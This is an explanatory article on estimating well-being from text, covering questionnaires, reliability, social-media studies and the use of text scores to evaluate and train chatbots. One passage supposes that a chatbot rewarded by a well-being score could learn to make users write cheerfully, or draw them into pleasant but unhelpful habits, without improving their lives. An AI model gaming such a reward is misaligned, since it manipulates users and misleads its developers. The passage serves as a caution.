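# Inferring well-being from language, and its use to evaluate and train AI systems

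## Well-being, questionnaires and the idea of reading well-being from text

Inferring well-being from language means using a person's written or spoken words to estimate how well their life is going. A computer program converts the words into a number, called a text-based score, which researchers usually check against the person's own answers to a questionnaire. Some programs use found text, which people wrote for another purpose, such as social media posts or chats with an AI assistant. Others use solicited text, which people write in answer to a question about their lives.

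The idea of reading well-being from text grew out of survey research. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). In *Predicting individual well-being through the language of social media*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2016) tried to predict people's life satisfaction from what they post online. They presented the method as a quick supplement to national surveys that cost millions of dollars.

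The interest has since spread to AI. People now ask chatbots for advice about relationships and hard decisions, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they optimise and evaluate for the user's long-term well-being. A text-based score looks like an easy way to do both, since users already supply the text. Whether it works well depends first on what the score should measure, and psychologists have given several answers.

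### What the questionnaires cover

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their own life. Researchers usually measure it with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three co-authors published in 1985. People mark how far they agree with each of its five statements. The scale leaves out particular areas such as health or money, which people can weigh however they choose, as Diener explains in *Satisfaction with Life Scale*. Large surveys often use a single question instead. In the best-known version, people imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, with the worst possible life for them at the bottom and the best at the top, and pick the step they stand on.

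Feelings, which psychologists call affect, are separate from life satisfaction. Researchers measure positive and negative feelings separately because early studies found them largely independent (Pavot, 2018, *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*). A person can feel a lot of both in the same month. Diener's term for the combination of life satisfaction, positive feeling and negative feeling is subjective well-being.

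Other psychologists thought this was too narrow. Martin Seligman proposed in 2011 that flourishing has five parts: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment, or PERMA for short. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, turned the theory into a questionnaire. They narrowed more than 700 candidate questions down to three for each part, plus eight on overall happiness, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health.

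Carol Ryff's 1989 model of psychological well-being has six dimensions: self-acceptance, good relations with others, autonomy (judging oneself by one's own standards), environmental mastery (a sense of managing one's surroundings), purpose in life and personal growth. Ryff deliberately left out happiness because she wanted to capture functioning well, in a tradition that goes back to the Greek philosophers. The sample items below for Ryff's scale come from *The words of our inner worlds*, a study of emotional language that used the scale's 18-item version. The questions on feelings come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025).

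| Construct | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Disagree to agree, 1 to 7 |
| Positive feeling | Yesterday: "How about happy?" | Not at all to all of the time, 0 to 10 |
| Negative feeling | Yesterday: "How about sad?" | The same |
| PERMA: positive emotion | "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" | Never to always, 0 to 10 |
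| PERMA: engagement | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | The same |
| PERMA: relationships | "To what extent do you feel loved?" | Not at all to completely, 0 to 10 |
| PERMA: meaning | "In general, to what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" | The same |
| PERMA: accomplishment | "How often do you achieve the important goals you have set for yourself?" | Never to always, 0 to 10 |
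| Ryff: purpose in life | "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them" | Agreement, 1 to 7 |
| Ryff: self-acceptance | "I like most parts of my personality" | The same |

Most of these answers usually rise and fall together, so the differences between them are easiest to see in unusual cases. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy at the same moment. The OECD recommends asking about pain over the past week as well as life satisfaction, and she could truthfully answer near the top of both scales. A single scale from bad feeling to good would have to place her somewhere in the middle, which would show neither her great pain nor her extreme happiness.

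Suppose a man's wife died three months ago. He is sad most days, but when asked how satisfied he is with his life as a whole, he may still answer 8 out of 10, thinking of a long marriage, his children and work he is proud of. The OECD's instructions to interviewers explain that the life satisfaction question asks for a reflective judgement, not a report of current mood. A program that counted sad words in his messages would detect his grief but not how satisfied he is with his life.

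The third case is a cheerful person who laughs a lot, worries little and sees no purpose in life. This person scores well on measures of feelings but poorly on the meaning element of PERMA and Ryff's purpose-in-life scale. Their score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale could be high or low, depending on whether the lack of purpose bothers them.

Such people may be uncommon. In *Measuring well-being*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) gave 517 American adults questionnaires for both subjective well-being and PERMA, and estimated a latent correlation of 0.98 between the two. A latent correlation measures how closely the underlying traits move together once a statistical model has removed the noise in the answers, and a value of 1 would mean that the two are indistinguishable. They also searched for types of people, such as a group high on happiness and low on meaning, but found only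 groups that were high, middling or low on everything.

The 0.98 correlation makes the result look tidier than it is. A more flexible statistical model of the same data gave two factors that correlated at 0.85 and did not match the two theories at all. Correlations between the separate subscales ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 in absolute value. PERMA's parts may well be ingredients of one thing, in which case a high overall correlation is expected and the parts can still be worth knowing. Butler and Kern recommend reporting the five scores side by side because someone who is low on relationships alone needs a different kind of help from someone who is low on meaning. The distinctions probably matter little when comparing the averages of large groups, but they matter a good deal for an individual like the widower.

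### How psychologists check a questionnaire

Most of the evidence on text-based scores is reported as correlations. A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures move together in a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both always rise together along a straight line). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation. Correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a program that rated everybody exactly two points too happy could still reach an r of 1.

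Psychologists check whether a questionnaire measures anything consistently before they ask whether it measures the right thing. This consistency is called reliability. Researchers estimate it in several ways. Internal consistency is the extent to which people answer the items of one scale in similar ways. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which Pavot says should be at least about 0.70 to 0.75 for a decent scale. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. When judges rate a piece of writing, researchers can also compute how well one judge agrees with another.

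The Satisfaction with Life Scale does well on these tests. *Psychological resource pathways to life satisfaction in South Africa and India* gives a range of 0.79 to 0.89 for its alpha. Its retest correlation falls considerably as the interval grows. NovoPsych's *Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)*, a test provider's summary of the literature, lists correlations of 0.84 after one month, 0.82 after two months, 0.54 after four years and 0.51 after five. Some of that decline is noise, but some is surely real, because people divorce, recover and change jobs. Feelings are less steady. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a retest correlation of only 0.54 after four to seven weeks in a German panel survey that asked people how often they had felt angry, worried, happy or sad over the previous four weeks.

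Unreliability puts a ceiling on how well anything else can agree with a questionnaire. If part of each answer is random, no other measure can predict that part, however good it is. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.82, a program that measured the underlying life satisfaction without error would correlate with it at √0.82, or about 0.91. If the program's scores were as noisy as the questionnaire's, the correlation could reach at most 0.82. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, use the second, lower ceiling and place it between 0.73 and 0.84 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, depending on how one estimates reliability.

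The formula works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If someone writes about their life and fills in the questionnaire ten minutes later in the same bad mood, the mood lowers both scores and makes the agreement between them look better than it is.

For some constructs the ceiling is low. The short version of Ryff's questionnaire has only three items per dimension, and *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* cites alphas of 0.33 to 0.56 from Ryff and Keyes. If those are the reliabilities, even a program that measured each construct perfectly could correlate with the six subscales at only about 0.57 to 0.75. Short scales generally have this problem, and designers sometimes accept it deliberately. Butler and Kern gave up some consistency so that three questions could cover different aspects of a component such as engagement, instead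 of repeating one question in three wordings. Engagement was their least consistent component, with an alpha of 0.72 across almost 32,000 people.

An instrument can give consistent readings without measuring what its makers intend, so the next check is validity. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. In Butler and Kern's data, the overall PERMA score correlated at 0.78 with life satisfaction and, as expected, at −0.61 with depression. Reports from spouses, friends and relatives provide a tougher test, since these people don't share the respondent's way of using a 0-to-10 scale. Pavot cites several studies in which such reports agreed with people's own ratings of their satisfaction.

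A measure should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it agrees less with measures of different things. Well-being most obviously needs to be separated from passing mood. In a 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, which would suggest that the answers partly reflect mood rather than considered judgement. Later research, reviewed by Pavot, found such effects to be small or absent. A text-based score must also separate well-being from mood, which is harder because what people write strongly reflects their mood at the time.

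### Four things a text may reveal

Suppose someone writes to a friend: "Dad's funeral was on Friday and I can't stop crying. But the kids were wonderful, and I keep thinking how lucky I've been." A program could be used to infer any of four things from this message.

One is the writer's current mood, which is low. Another is the writer's judgement of their life, which seems favourable, though nobody has asked for it and a reader has to infer it from half a sentence. The third is how good the described life is, which the reader judges using some view about what makes a life go well. A reader who prizes close families would rate this life highly but might give a rather low rating to the life of the cheerful person without purpose, who might disagree.

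The fourth is the effect of the text on its reader. The message might move the friend or upset her. This concerns her well-being, which may be quite different from the writer's. In *Theorizing Improved NLP Features for Promoting Behavior*, Cornwell, Delellis and colleagues want software that detects and promotes messages likely to do people good. They point to evidence that an expression of thanks may raise the well-being of both the giver and the recipient.

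The differences among the four are clearest in conversations with an AI system. The user's messages may contain signs of their mood and judgement. The system's replies contain neither. They are at most about the user, and they matter for their effect on the user who reads them. A score built to detect a writer's contentment therefore doesn't measure a reader's comfort when it is applied to the system's replies.

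A single message can be happy or sad, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that well-being is an attribute of a person. They had crowd workers rate individual tweets and status updates, built models that score one message at a time, and then evaluated user-level predictions separately. A program can be good at scoring messages but mediocre at estimating a person's well-being, because people don't post a representative sample of their lives.

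### Measuring with a score and optimising it

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a text word by word. Chatbots are language models with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or another program gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. In the common form that Anderson and colleagues describe, the reward comes from human raters, who compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. A developer could instead collect what users write after talking to the model, score that text for well-being, and reward the model when the score is high.

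The score has to be much better for this than for measurement. Someone who only measures leaves the texts as they are, so the score can contain a good deal of error as long as it is right on average for the kind of text people ordinarily write. Pavot notes that in a large survey, one respondent's bad morning cancels out another's good one. A fairly noisy score could still show that one group of users is doing better than another, if the errors are in the same direction in both groups.

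Optimising for a well-being score favours high scores, which tend to contain errors that inflate them. In the simplest case, a score is the truth plus unrelated noise, and the best estimate of a person's true distance from the average is their score's distance from the average multiplied by the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, people who score 20 points above average are really about 16 points above, on average. This is harmless by itself, but training a model can also change the errors. If cheerful wording raises the score, answers that lead users to write cheerfully will earn reward whether or not anyone's life has improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

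Training a system to raise one construct might not raise the others, even though they are closely related. Goodman and colleagues found that happiness and meaning go together in people whose lives no one had arranged to raise one without the other, but training might arrange them that way. Anderson and colleagues give the example of scrolling through social media with a bag of snacks, which people enjoy while knowing that it isn't good for them. A system that led people to do this more often could raise every answer about yesterday's feelings without improving anything else in the table.

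They propose using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, to evaluate AI systems in studies. They also suggest asking willing users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. These follow-ups would be used first for evaluation, and would become training signals only where researchers had validated them.

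## Estimating life satisfaction from social media posts

The earliest programs for this task counted words. A researcher supplies a list of positive words and a list of negative ones, and the program calculates what share of a text's words appear on each list. Take the post "Great weekend with friends, lovely weather, but I hate Mondays". Two of its ten words (great and lovely) appear on a typical positive list and one (hate) on a typical negative list, so the post is 20% positive and 10% negative. Subtracting the negative share from the positive share gives a net score of +10 percentage points.

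Many studies took their word lists from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into several dozen categories, including anger, family and religion as well as positive and negative emotion. Word counting is fast, and anyone can check how a score was calculated. But it ignores context, so "Not a great weekend" counts as positive. "Happy birthday, Dad" also counts as positive, though it reveals almost nothing about how the writer is doing. Averaging over many posts tends to cancel out random errors, but not those caused by habits like sending birthday wishes.

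### Happiness indices for whole populations

Facebook's Gross National Happiness index, which Adam Kramer introduced in 2010, applied word counting to the posts of about 100 million users, according to *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015). The posts were status updates, in which people told their friends what they were doing or thinking. Because positive words are more common than negative ones, Kramer put the two on the same footing by measuring how unusual each day's share was:

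index = (positive share − its average) / its standard deviation − (negative share − its average) / its standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. If positive words are two standard deviations more common than usual on a given day, and negative words are one standard deviation more common, the index is +1.

The Hedonometer, which Peter Dodds and colleagues described in 2011, replaced the two lists with a single graded one. Paid workers rated some 10,000 common words from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). A text's score is the average rating of its words, leaving out those near the middle of the scale. If the raters gave "great", "lovely", "weekend" and "friends" 8 each, "hate" 2 and "Mondays" 3, the post above would score 37 ÷ 6, or about 6.2. "Friends" and "weekend" now raise the score, although neither word names an emotion. Dodds and colleagues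 applied the method to 46 billion words that 63 million Twitter users wrote over 33 months.

Liu, Tov and colleagues (2015) recount in *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?* that the Facebook index rose on Fridays, fell on Mondays, peaked at Christmas and Thanksgiving, and dropped when Michael Jackson died. These changes seemed plausible for a measure of well-being, but the holiday peaks are weak evidence because people write "Happy Thanksgiving" whatever their mood.

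In *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2014) tested the index more strictly. Every day for a year, they gave the Satisfaction with Life Scale to an average of 34 Facebook users. They averaged the answers by day, week, month, quarter and half-year and compared them with the index over the same periods. The two were not significantly correlated, and the coefficient was negative. Average life satisfaction was somewhat higher when people used more negative words. The team concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or well-being.

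Liu and colleagues object that 34 people a day is too few, and the arithmetic supports this. Individual answers on the scale have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the average of 34 answers is typically off by 1.4 ÷ √34, or roughly a quarter of a point. A whole population's life satisfaction is unlikely to change that much overnight. Monthly averages use about a thousand people and are much steadier, but a year has only twelve of them, and a correlation across twelve data points must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. The conclusion about mood also goes too far, because the Satisfaction with Life Scale does not measure mood. Still, nothing in the results supports using the index to follow life satisfaction over time, which would be the purpose of a "national happiness" index.

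Word counts can also be compared between people, as Liu and colleagues did with 1,124 users of myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests and, with permission, collected users' posts for research. Each participant had posted at least once in every quarter of the year before taking the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The share of positive words had no significant correlation with life satisfaction in any quarter or over the whole year. The share of negative words was slightly more informative, with a correlation of −0.15 for the latest three months, between −0.10 and −0.12 for the two quarters before that, and close to zero for the oldest quarter.

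Other Facebook studies also found that negative language tracks life satisfaction more closely than positive language does. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2017), life satisfaction correlated at 0.08 with the share of positive posts and at −0.23 with the share of negative posts. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a different questionnaire and sample, and reported correlations of 0.11 for positive words and −0.23 for negative words. Kramer's index weights positive and negative language equally, so the less informative positive part dilutes the negative part. In Chen and colleagues' data, a net sentiment score correlated with life satisfaction at 0.21, slightly less closely than the share of negative posts alone.

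### Learning from rated posts

A word list contains its compiler's guesses about which words go with happiness. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to estimate those links from data. They started with single posts and then moved on to people.

In the first stage, paid workers read 5,100 posts and rated each one on eleven scales, one for life satisfaction and ten for the positive and negative sides of each part of PERMA. For example, a post about a loving family would rate highly on positive relationships, and one about a bitter quarrel would rate highly on negative relationships.

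The researchers then turned each post into a long row of numbers, called features, which recorded the words, short phrases and topics it contained. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur together. An algorithm finds these groups without anyone naming them in advance. One topic that Bonner and colleagues used contains "birthday", "party", "celebrating" and "cake". Topics help because most words are rare. Even if "cake" appears in few rated posts, a program can still learn something about it from other posts about parties.

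A method called ridge regression linked the features to the ratings. It predicts a rating by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, and it chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × Σ (weight)².

The first part is ordinary regression, which minimises the errors. On its own it would fail here, because there are thousands of features and only 5,100 posts. If a rare word appeared in one very happy post, ordinary regression could give it a huge weight from that one post. The second part penalises large weights, so a feature gets one only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The researcher sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

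The resulting models' predictions correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.66 for positive relationships but only about 0.31 for negative meaning. This is probably because people who write about those they love use recognisable words, whereas few people say outright that their life lacks purpose. Both correlations measure agreement with strangers who read the posts, not whether the writers themselves felt loved or purposeless.

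In the second stage, Schwartz and colleagues estimated the life satisfaction of individual users, using questionnaires from 2,198 of them. They ran the message models on each user's posts and averaged the scores for positive relationships, negative emotion and so on. They then trained another model to predict the questionnaire score from these averages and the words, phrases and topics in everything the user had written.

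The model's predictions correlated with self-reported life satisfaction at 0.301 without the averaged message scores and 0.333 with them. Two existing word-count indices correlated at 0.210 and 0.108. The full model accounted for 11% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with about 4% for the better index, so learning the weights from data clearly improved on fixed lists. Only two of the 11 percentage points came from adding the message scores, which required laborious rating of posts.

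### What a correlation of 0.33 means for one person

Liu and colleagues report that 99,408 myPersonality users scored an average of 4.38 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.37. Someone who knew nothing about a user could guess 4.38 every time and would typically be off by 1.37 points. The typical error of a prediction that correlates at r with the truth is

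standard deviation × √(1 − r²) = 1.37 × √(1 − 0.333²) ≈ 1.29.

Reading all of a person's posts thus reduces the typical error by about 6%.

A user whose language score is one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. The best estimate of her life satisfaction is 4.38 + 0.333 × 1.37, or 4.84. The range that would contain the true answer 95% of the time extends about 2.5 points either side, from 2.3 to beyond the top of the scale, so she could be very dissatisfied with her life or very satisfied. The program would correctly pick the more satisfied of two randomly chosen users about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

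Noise in the questionnaire explains little of the low correlation. Liu and colleagues found a reliability of 0.82 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, so a perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise the correlation only from the 0.33 that Schwartz and colleagues found to about 0.37. The language score is also fairly stable, with a retest correlation of 0.62 over six months. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.62 could correlate at up to 0.71 if they measured the same thing, which is more than twice the observed 0.33. A good part of the stable variation in the language score therefore probably reflects something other than life satisfaction, such as personality, age or a habitual style of posting.

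Estimates are more accurate for groups than for individuals, since individual errors partly cancel out. Bonner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which the average correlation was 0.33 for individuals and 0.54 for regions. However, some word lists have ranked regions in the wrong order.

### Later attempts

Chen and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.36 in 2017. They started with 3,324 myPersonality users who had completed the life satisfaction scale and shared their posts, the same number as Liu and colleagues, and kept the 2,612 who had written at least 30 updates. They took 2,000 topics from an earlier Facebook project and the 66 categories in LIWC, then used a statistical filter to reduce the topics to 117 and the categories to 13. They also added three measures of how positive or negative each person's posts were. They made the predictions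 with a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Unlike ridge regression, a random forest can use combinations of features, so a word can affect the prediction only for people who also write about something else.

Chen and colleagues also changed how they scored topics. The usual formula multiplies how often a person uses each word by the probability that the word signals the topic, then adds up the results. In the published topic list, "driveway" belonged only to a topic about snow and winter traffic, so its probability was 1, while the probability for "ice" was 0.049. One mention of "driveway" therefore counted as much as about twenty mentions of "ice", which makes little sense for someone who has written only a few hundred words. Chen and colleagues instead counted each appearance of a topic word equally.

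The model was tested on 739 people whose data had not been used to build it. The correlation was 0.29 with LIWC categories alone, 0.33 with topics alone and 0.36 with everything together. The typical error was 1.30 points, compared with 1.37 for guessing the middle score every time. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.36 runs from about 0.30 to 0.42, which includes Schwartz and colleagues' 0.333. The new method may have been slightly better, or the test sample may have been slightly easier to predict.

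*Sensing Subjective Well-being from Social Media* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2014) reports seemingly stronger results from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In the study, 1,785 active users completed questionnaires on their feelings and on Ryff's six dimensions of well-being. A model that combined language, online behaviour and demographics (age, sex and type of town) reached correlations between 0.27 and 0.60 with their scores. Overall, language alone did no better than demographics alone. The highest correlation, 0.60 for personal growth, is hard to explain because any two of the three kinds of information together reached at most 0.24. The team tried four algorithms and reported the best result for each dimension, which tends to select results inflated by chance.

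*Sensing Psychological Well-being Using Social Media Language* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language alone and reported correlations of 0.49 to 0.54 with Ryff's six dimensions. Han and colleagues counted words from six Chinese dictionaries, including one of words associated with suicide and one of moral terms, in the posts of 1,427 people. Scores from each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered posts correlated at 0.65 to 0.85, so the method was fairly consistent. It was worse at distinguishing the dimensions. Predicted environmental mastery correlated at 0.65 with predicted self-acceptance but at only 0.49 with people's own answers about environmental mastery, so all six scores may largely reflect a general positive outlook. The data date from 2012 and 2013, and Han and colleagues had not tested the model on a new set of people.

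In a January 2026 paper, Bonner and colleagues examined how much language adds to what could be known about people's well-being without it. They recruited 2,644 Americans in full-time work during May and June 2020 and collected their Facebook posts. Participants rated how well words such as "happy", "comfortable", "meaningful" and "interesting" described their lives, which gave separate scores for happiness, meaning and psychological richness (having varied and interesting experiences). The researchers analyzed the posts using LIWC and the same 2,000 topics as before, so the study applies methods from the 2010s to newer participants.

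| Study | People | What the questionnaire measured | r from language alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | 2,198 on Facebook | Life satisfaction | 0.33 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,612 on Facebook | Life satisfaction | 0.36 |
| Hao and colleagues | 1,785 on Weibo | Feelings and Ryff's dimensions | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Han and colleagues | 1,427 on Weibo | Ryff's dimensions | 0.49 to 0.54 |
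| Bonner and colleagues | 2,644 on Facebook | Happiness | 0.27 |
| Bonner and colleagues | 2,644 on Facebook | Meaning | 0.29 |

In Bonner and colleagues' sample, predictions from age, gender, income and education alone had correlations of 0.23 for happiness and 0.26 for meaning. Adding language features (LIWC and topics) raised these to 0.25 and 0.29, but neither gain was statistically significant. Language significantly improved prediction only for psychological richness, raising the correlation from 0.13 to 0.21. For happiness, the full model did slightly worse than LIWC alone, which suggests that 2,000 topics were too many for a sample of this size.

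This casts doubt on the older results too. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a constant guess, so it is unclear how much of their 0.36 could have come from age and income alone. If a program has mainly learned to recognise prosperous, educated people from their vocabulary, it may rank strangers by life satisfaction with modest success but fail to detect when one of them becomes happier or more miserable.

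### Listening instead of asking

Some researchers think that questionnaires are misleading, which would make correlations with them a poor test. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* argues that "not asking" is the only way to avoid the biases of self-report, and proposes studying what people write online of their own accord instead.

There is good evidence for those biases. Earlier questions in a survey can bring one part of life to mind and affect how people rate their life as a whole. People also compare themselves with others, and different people use the numbers on a scale differently. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* cites the economist Angus Deaton, who studied daily American surveys from the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010. Asking about politics just before the question about life changed the answers by far more than the crisis did at its worst. Deaton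 also complained that the answers changed more in response to Valentine's Day than to a doubling of unemployment.

Chen and colleagues also point out some practical advantages of using posts. Someone who fills in the same form every week may start repeating old answers. In experience sampling, where a phone or pager prompts people several times a day to report how they feel, the interruptions may annoy them. Posts often go back years, so a researcher can study a period before anyone thought of running a survey. One bad morning should also affect an average over hundreds of posts less than it affects a single questionnaire.

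Nearly all the programs described above learned from questionnaires, so they will also learn any biases in people's answers that show up in their language. If people who like to appear contented exaggerate on the form and also post cheerfully, a model will learn that cheerful posts go with high satisfaction, and the shared exaggeration will raise the correlation between its predictions and the answers. Word-count indices avoid this because they don't learn from questionnaires, but they peak at Christmas and Thanksgiving, much as the measure Deaton complained about peaks on Valentine's Day.

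To show that estimating life satisfaction from posts works better than asking people, one would have to compare both methods with something else, such as health, behaviour or the judgement of close friends. Kjell and colleagues call for such comparisons in their work on written answers, which agree with questionnaires much more closely than posts do. Chen and colleagues came close to making one, with 386 users who had also taken a test for symptoms of depression. Life satisfaction predicted from posts correlated with these symptoms at −0.23, and questionnaire scores at −0.27. The predictions did nearly as well as the questionnaire, and the comparison somewhat favours the questionnaire because the depression test was also a self-report. Both correlations are surprisingly weak, given how closely life satisfaction and depression are related.

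A more basic reply is that life satisfaction is a personal judgement, so there are good philosophical grounds for letting people report it themselves, as *Non-Traditional Measures of Subjective Well-Being and Their Validity* points out. Although a thermometer can show that someone who feels cold has a fever, no reading of a person's posts could show that they are satisfied with a life they sincerely say disappoints them. At most, it could suggest that they had answered carelessly or dishonestly.

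### What people post, and who posts

People write status updates for an audience that often includes colleagues, relatives and old schoolmates. Psychologists call the effort to make a good impression on such an audience self-presentation or impression management. In Chen and colleagues' data, 2,088 of the 2,612 users had more positive than negative posts. Liu and colleagues had predicted from earlier work on impression management that positive words would reveal little about life satisfaction, since nearly everyone feels some pressure to sound cheerful. Negative words should reveal more, because people who complain in public are going against that pressure. Liu and colleagues' results fit this account, as do the lopsided correlations in the other two Facebook samples. However, none of these studies measured impression management directly, and other explanations are possible. For example,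 positive words may appear more often in greetings and set phrases.

People also choose what they post about. Chen and colleagues found no direct sign of income among the topics that predicted life satisfaction, although the two are known to correlate. They suggest that people consider it improper to discuss their finances on Facebook. They also compared the tone of posts about various activities with the results of an experience-sampling study. Meals and talking to friends were pleasant in both, and school and mathematics were unpleasant. But people reported feeling worse than average while doing chores (−0.21 standard deviations), whereas Facebook posts about chores were more cheerful than average (+0.30).

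Chen and colleagues think that people write about chores before or after doing them, when they look forward to finishing or feel proud of having finished. That is plausible, and it means that the posts and the prompts measured different things. People post about moments they consider worth sharing, which rarely include scrubbing an oven before it is clean. Averaging over more posts reduces random error but can't recover the hours that people never write about. This is one reason why Liu and colleagues gained nothing by pooling a full year of positive words.

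The studies leave out most people who rarely post. Of the 99,408 people in Liu and colleagues' data who took the life satisfaction scale, only 3,324 gave access to their updates, and only a third of those had posted in every quarter. Those who remained used more positive and negative emotion words than some 150,000 users who had shared posts without taking the scale. Negative emotion words made up 2.5% of their writing, compared with 1.8% for the larger group. Bonner and colleagues required at least 500 words of posts, and both Weibo teams required 500 posts. Han and colleagues' participants had a median age of 23.

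The reported correlations therefore apply to people who write a lot in public and agree to let researchers read it. Liu and colleagues suggest that quieter users' few posts may contain too little information to score, or that these users may care less about the impression they make and write more candidly, in which case even their positive words could be informative.

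## Whether the estimates hold across places, groups and cultures

A text-based score carries over to a new population if the same number indicates the same level of well-being there, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which labels expressions of grievance in several European languages, tests for invariance and pools languages only where it holds. Most of the Facebook and Weibo studies could not test for it because they evaluated each program on people similar to those it had learned from.

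A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

score = a + b × well-being + error.

Here a is the starting level of the score and b is how much it rises with each extra point of well-being. If a is lower for people who write in a certain dialect, they will look less happy than they are. If b is smaller for them, the same improvement in well-being will raise their scores by less, and if b is close to zero, their scores contain almost no information about their well-being. A difference in a between groups doesn't affect the correlation within each group, so a program could reach an r of 0.5 within each of two dialect groups and still be wrong about which group is happier.

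### Positive words in unhappy counties

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, looked for such errors across the United States. They collected over a billion tweets with known locations and 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey, all from 2009 to 2015. They averaged both by county and compared the two sets of averages in the 1,208 counties that had enough tweets and at least 300 survey respondents. The survey asked about life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 ladder, and about happiness, worry and sadness.

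Average life satisfaction was lower in counties where people used more positive words. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC's list of positive words and −0.27 for the Hedonometer's rated words. Life satisfaction was also lower where people used more negative words, as expected. Estimates from models that learned their weights from data correlated with the survey measures in the expected direction. The best of these models, which Jaidka and colleagues trained directly on the county survey results, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64.

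A few very common words caused much of the reversal. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words LIWC counted. People write "lol" when something amuses them, but also when flirting, being sarcastic or showing sympathy. All three words were more common in poorer and less happy counties, and they were frequent enough to outweigh hundreds of rarer words. Some supposedly negative words, such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and more educated people use them more.

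| Word list | r with life satisfaction | r with income and education | r with happiness | r with happiness after removing frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | −0.40 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Hedonometer | −0.27 | −0.43 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

Removing the three words from LIWC, and 15 from the Hedonometer, gave both correlations the right sign, but they were still weak, explaining less than 3% of the variation. Jaidka and colleagues needed the survey to identify the misleading words, so a researcher without a survey would not have known which words to remove.

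### Income and education

The reversal is a case of confounding, in which a third factor is related to two things and makes them appear to be connected. Jaidka and colleagues combined each county's income and education into one index, which correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction. If this index were the only link between positive words and life satisfaction, their correlation would be the product of the two links:

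LIWC: −0.40 × 0.59 ≈ −0.24
Hedonometer: −0.43 × 0.59 ≈ −0.25

The observed values of −0.21 and −0.27 are very close to these. The word lists mostly detected that a county was poor and less educated, and provided almost no further information about how satisfied its residents were.

Controlling for income and education also weakened most of the correlations for the models that learned from data, though some of these models still predicted part of the variation in happiness. But the pattern stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for age, gender and race, compared only counties within the same state, or reweighted both samples to match the census.

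Poorer counties are less satisfied on average, so a model that recognises them from their vocabulary will rank counties fairly well. The trained models used words like "taxes" and "mortgages", which sound unpleasant but are more common where people own homes and earn more. But the index of income and education does about as well as the best language model, and governments already collect those figures. A model that relies on signs of income could also miss changes in well-being, as with individual users. Jaidka and colleagues found that a model trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 lost little accuracy in 2015 and 2016. That is encouraging, but the model could have stayed accurate just by recognising prosperous counties, which mostly stay prosperous over three years.

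### From a county to a person

Jaidka and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions. For the models that learned from data, the correlations still had the expected sign, but all were below 0.25. LIWC's positive words had a correlation of 0.04 with well-being among these users, compared with −0.21 with life satisfaction across counties.

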